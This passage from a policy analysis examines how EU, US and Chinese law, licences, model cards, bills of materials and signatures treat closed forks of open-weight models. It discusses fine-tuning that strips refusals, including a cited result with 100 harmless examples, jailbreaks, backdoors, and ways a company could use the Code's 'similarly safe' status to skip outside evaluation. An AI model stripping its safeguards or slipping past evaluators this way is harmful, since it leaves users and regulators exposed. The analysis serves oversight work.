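Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, and give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. For a fork, the European Commission limits these duties to the modification. The fork's maker can add its changes and new data sources to the parent's documentation, so recipients should be able to identify the parent. People who only use the finished product have no right to see the documentation.

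Providers must publish a summary of their model's training content. The Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, has a field for model dependencies, where the maker of a fork names the model it modified. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring public disclosure of the parent. It applies only to makers that count as providers, so Composer 2 would need such an entry, but a lightly fine-tuned customer-service model would not.

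The parent's developer may have published much less than the maker of a fork needs. A developer that releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties, including the duty to record evaluation results, if the model poses no systemic risk. The exemption doesn't cover a closed fork, because its maker keeps the weights private and charges for access. The maker could therefore owe documentation for its fork while having no official record of the parent to add to.

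The EU AI Act requires the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model to document its testing, but not to run a refusal test or compare the fork with its parent. The act explicitly requires testing only for models with systemic risk, where the EU's Code of Practice also becomes relevant.

### The shortcut for similar models

Providers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. It relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a signatory compares with a "safe reference model" separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

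A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
2. The signatory knows enough about the model. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models and for any model where it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
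3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the model meets the date condition without anyone having assessed it. CAISI's jailbreak results for a later version might still count as reasonable grounds against using R1 as a reference. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, so it would need a full assessment and a report to the AI Office. It is also debatable whether a company with only the weights knows enough, since the reports have to describe the training method and data.

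For the fork itself, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. The fork's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or increases too small to matter. There must be no known difference between the two models, for example in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

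Suppose a fork is exactly as skilled at cyberattacks as its parent, but refuses 40 per cent of requests for them where the parent refused 95 per cent. The fork meets the benchmark condition because its skill hasn't changed. A more rigorous benchmark would not detect the change in refusals. Samwald and colleagues want evaluators to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. That is the right way to measure capability, but it removes the difference between this fork and its parent. The company might also meet the condition on risk scenarios, since an attacker would use both models in much the same way but succeed more often with the fork.

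The outcome therefore depends on the condition about differences. If the company has tested refusals and seen them fall from 95 to 40 per cent, it knows of a difference in safety mitigations that would foreseeably increase the risk, and the fork doesn't meet the condition. If it hasn't tested them, the wording lets it argue that it knows of no such difference. The AI Office could answer that the company knew it had trained the model further, and that published experiments give reasonable grounds to expect weaker refusals. That seems the better reading, especially as signatories must allow a wide safety margin for missing information.

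The status has considerable practical value. A signatory with a similarly safe model doesn't have to:

- commission independent external evaluations before release;
- give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, including the version with the fewest safeguards;
- send the AI Office a fresh report every six months, if the model qualifies for every identified risk;
- publish a summary of its report.

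Most of these checks might reveal the lost refusals to an outsider. The company must still justify the status to the AI Office and carry out its own evaluations, which should examine whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning. A careful signatory would probably find the problem during these evaluations. However, the depth of the tests depends on how much the company's risk decision relies on the safeguards, so a company that considers its fork too weak to be dangerous could test refusals only lightly.

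If a parent loses its status, for example because somebody finds a serious flaw in it, the Code gives the maker of the fork six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment the maker had skipped. A commercial fork that changes several times a day would go through hundreds of versions in that time.

### Where "safely derived models" comes from

Some safety policies use the phrase "safely derived models" for a similar exemption. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses it in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers to adapt. Under the template, a developer that makes minor modifications to a model it has already assessed may skip some or all of the process if the reasons for accepting the original "clearly apply" to the new one. METR attributes the term to the Code of Practice and based the template on the Code's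 third draft, from March 2025. Hugging Face commented on that draft in *EU AI Act* and welcomed the measure for avoiding duplicated effort on derived models.

The final Code refers instead to similarly safe or safer models, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) made the same change in its August and November versions. METR's earlier paragraph covered modifications of a model that the same developer had already assessed, so a company that downloaded someone else's weights could not rely on that paragraph without assessing the parent first. Under the final Code, the reference model can come from another developer, and the new model need not descend from it, so a fork of one parent could in theory qualify by comparison with a different model.

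### The United States and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

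Read alone, this rule would count a parent's compute toward its fork's total, as in the EU. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power in training. On the more natural reading, a company doesn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a very large parent, and the rule mainly stops a developer from splitting its own training into smaller pieces. If Composer 2's total is around 2.3 × 10²⁵, the act doesn't cover it on either reading.

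A covered developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act does not specifically require developers to name a parent model or compare refusals with it.

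Congress has addressed Chinese models through procurement. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek out of its systems, so a contractor that sells the department a closed product now has a reason to know which model it was built from. It is less clear whether such a rule covers a model that an American company made from DeepSeek's weights, and the department couldn't learn from a rule based on nationality whether the fork had kept its parent's refusals.

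China places more of the testing on the company that offers the finished service. Under the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, issued in February 2024 by the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, a company that builds a public service on another developer's model must use one that the developer has registered with the authorities. The company must also test its own service with at least 300 questions drawn from a set that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. In September 2024, TC260 listed the spread of flaws through model reuse as a risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

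This is a re-test in the sense used here, and it includes over-refusal, which the American and European rules don't measure directly. It applies regardless of how much compute the company used, if any. But many of the questions concern content that the Chinese government prohibits, so a pass is weak evidence about how the service handles biology or cyberattacks. The test also measures the service with its filters on, so a good keyword filter could hide the model's loss of refusals.

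### What licences require

A parent model's licence can require attribution even where no law does. Conventional licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which cover DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and many Qwen models, mainly require anyone who redistributes the files to keep the original notices. A company that runs its fork on its own servers doesn't distribute the weights, so its customers may never see those notices.

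Moonshot added a licence clause that requires commercial products using Kimi K2.5 or a derivative to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in the user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, or about $83 million a month, so the clause seems to cover Composer 2. Moonshot's separate commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI may have changed the terms.

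The clause could also affect Moonshot's position in Europe. The European Commission accepts attribution requirements in a free and open-source licence but rejects restrictions triggered by the number of users, such as the need for an extra licence above a certain size. Moonshot's clause requires attribution only above a certain size, so it falls between the two. If the Commission rejected the clause, Moonshot would lose its exemption and have to document Kimi K2.5 for the companies that build on it.

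Even if the maker of a fork complied fully, customers would learn only a name, since the clause doesn't require the maker to describe the fork's training or repeat any test.

### Cards, bills of materials and signatures

A model card is a document that describes a model's purpose, training and test results. On Hugging Face, a card can name the parent model and state whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, but this entry is optional and unverified. A common weakness for safety purposes is that a maker can copy the parent's test results into the fork's card. Readers may mistake them for new measurements unless the card states the exact version tested.

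A bill of materials for AI extends the component lists that software companies already keep for their programs. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe models and datasets in a form that software can read. CycloneDX has fields for a component's ancestors and the changes made to it, and it can hold a model card with performance measures. If companies filled these in, a customer could find forks of a flawed parent without running ancestry tests. But a file can be valid even if the vendor has entered false information or left out the ancestor.

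Model signing lets anyone with a model's files check that they are exactly what the signer released. The signer computes a hash, a short number that changes if the file changes, for each file and signs the list of hashes with a cryptographic key. This helps a company make sure that nobody inserted a backdoor between the developer's upload and its own download, but it can't rule out a backdoor that was already there when the developer signed.

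The parent model's signature stops matching once the company changes the weights. The company can sign its fork, but the new signature identifies only the company and the files, and customers of a hosted product can't check it.

| Record | Parent | Changes | Safety tests repeated on the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU provider documentation | Named in the public training summary | Yes, mostly for regulators and integrators | Evaluation required only for models with systemic risk |
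| Kimi K2.5's naming clause | Yes, in large commercial products | No | No |
| Model card | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| AI bill of materials | Field available | Field available | Can be included |
| Model signature | No | No | No |

The existing tools could do more in combination. A company could sign a statement that lists the hash of the parent, each training or compression step, the hash of the finished fork, and the test results for that hash. If the company quantized the model afterwards, the hash would change, showing that the results belonged to an earlier version. An auditor with access to the company's servers could confirm that the tested weights were the ones in use. The company would still need to update the statement with every release.

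### How much to ask of small companies

The case for lighter duties is strong if the alternative is to treat every modifier like a frontier developer. Millions of public models exist, and most changes are minor. The European Commission defends its high threshold as support for innovation. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for an evaluation team for most systemic risks, and a small company could build its whole fork in less time. A customer-service model that has lost some refusals also adds little to the overall danger from open weights, since anyone who wants an unsafe version of the parent can make one.

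That last argument is about what a determined attacker gains, so it doesn't help a school or bank that bought the product because the parent had a good safety record. The damage to refusals also isn't proportional to the size of the change. Hsiung and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples, and the EU criterion would treat a run like that as negligible.

A smaller duty would answer most of the objection about cost. The law could require anyone selling access to a fork to name the parent, list the kinds of change made, and report a paired refusal test on a few hundred requests. Naming the parent costs almost nothing, although it may embarrass the vendor. A short test costs little compared with training, but regulators would have to decide which requests to use, and companies would soon train for a fixed public set. Regulators could instead let each company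 choose its own requests and keep the answers for inspection.

EU rules already imply that the parent's developer bears some responsibility for small forks. The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change systemic risk. Smaller changes are presumably foreseeable, and the Code expects developers' safeguards to account for fine-tuning attacks and how they release the model. This division of responsibility is reasonable when the parent has systemic risk and its developer has signed the Code. If the parent was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, as Kimi K2.5 was on the estimate above, neither its developer nor a company that fine-tunes it lightly and sells the result has such a duty.
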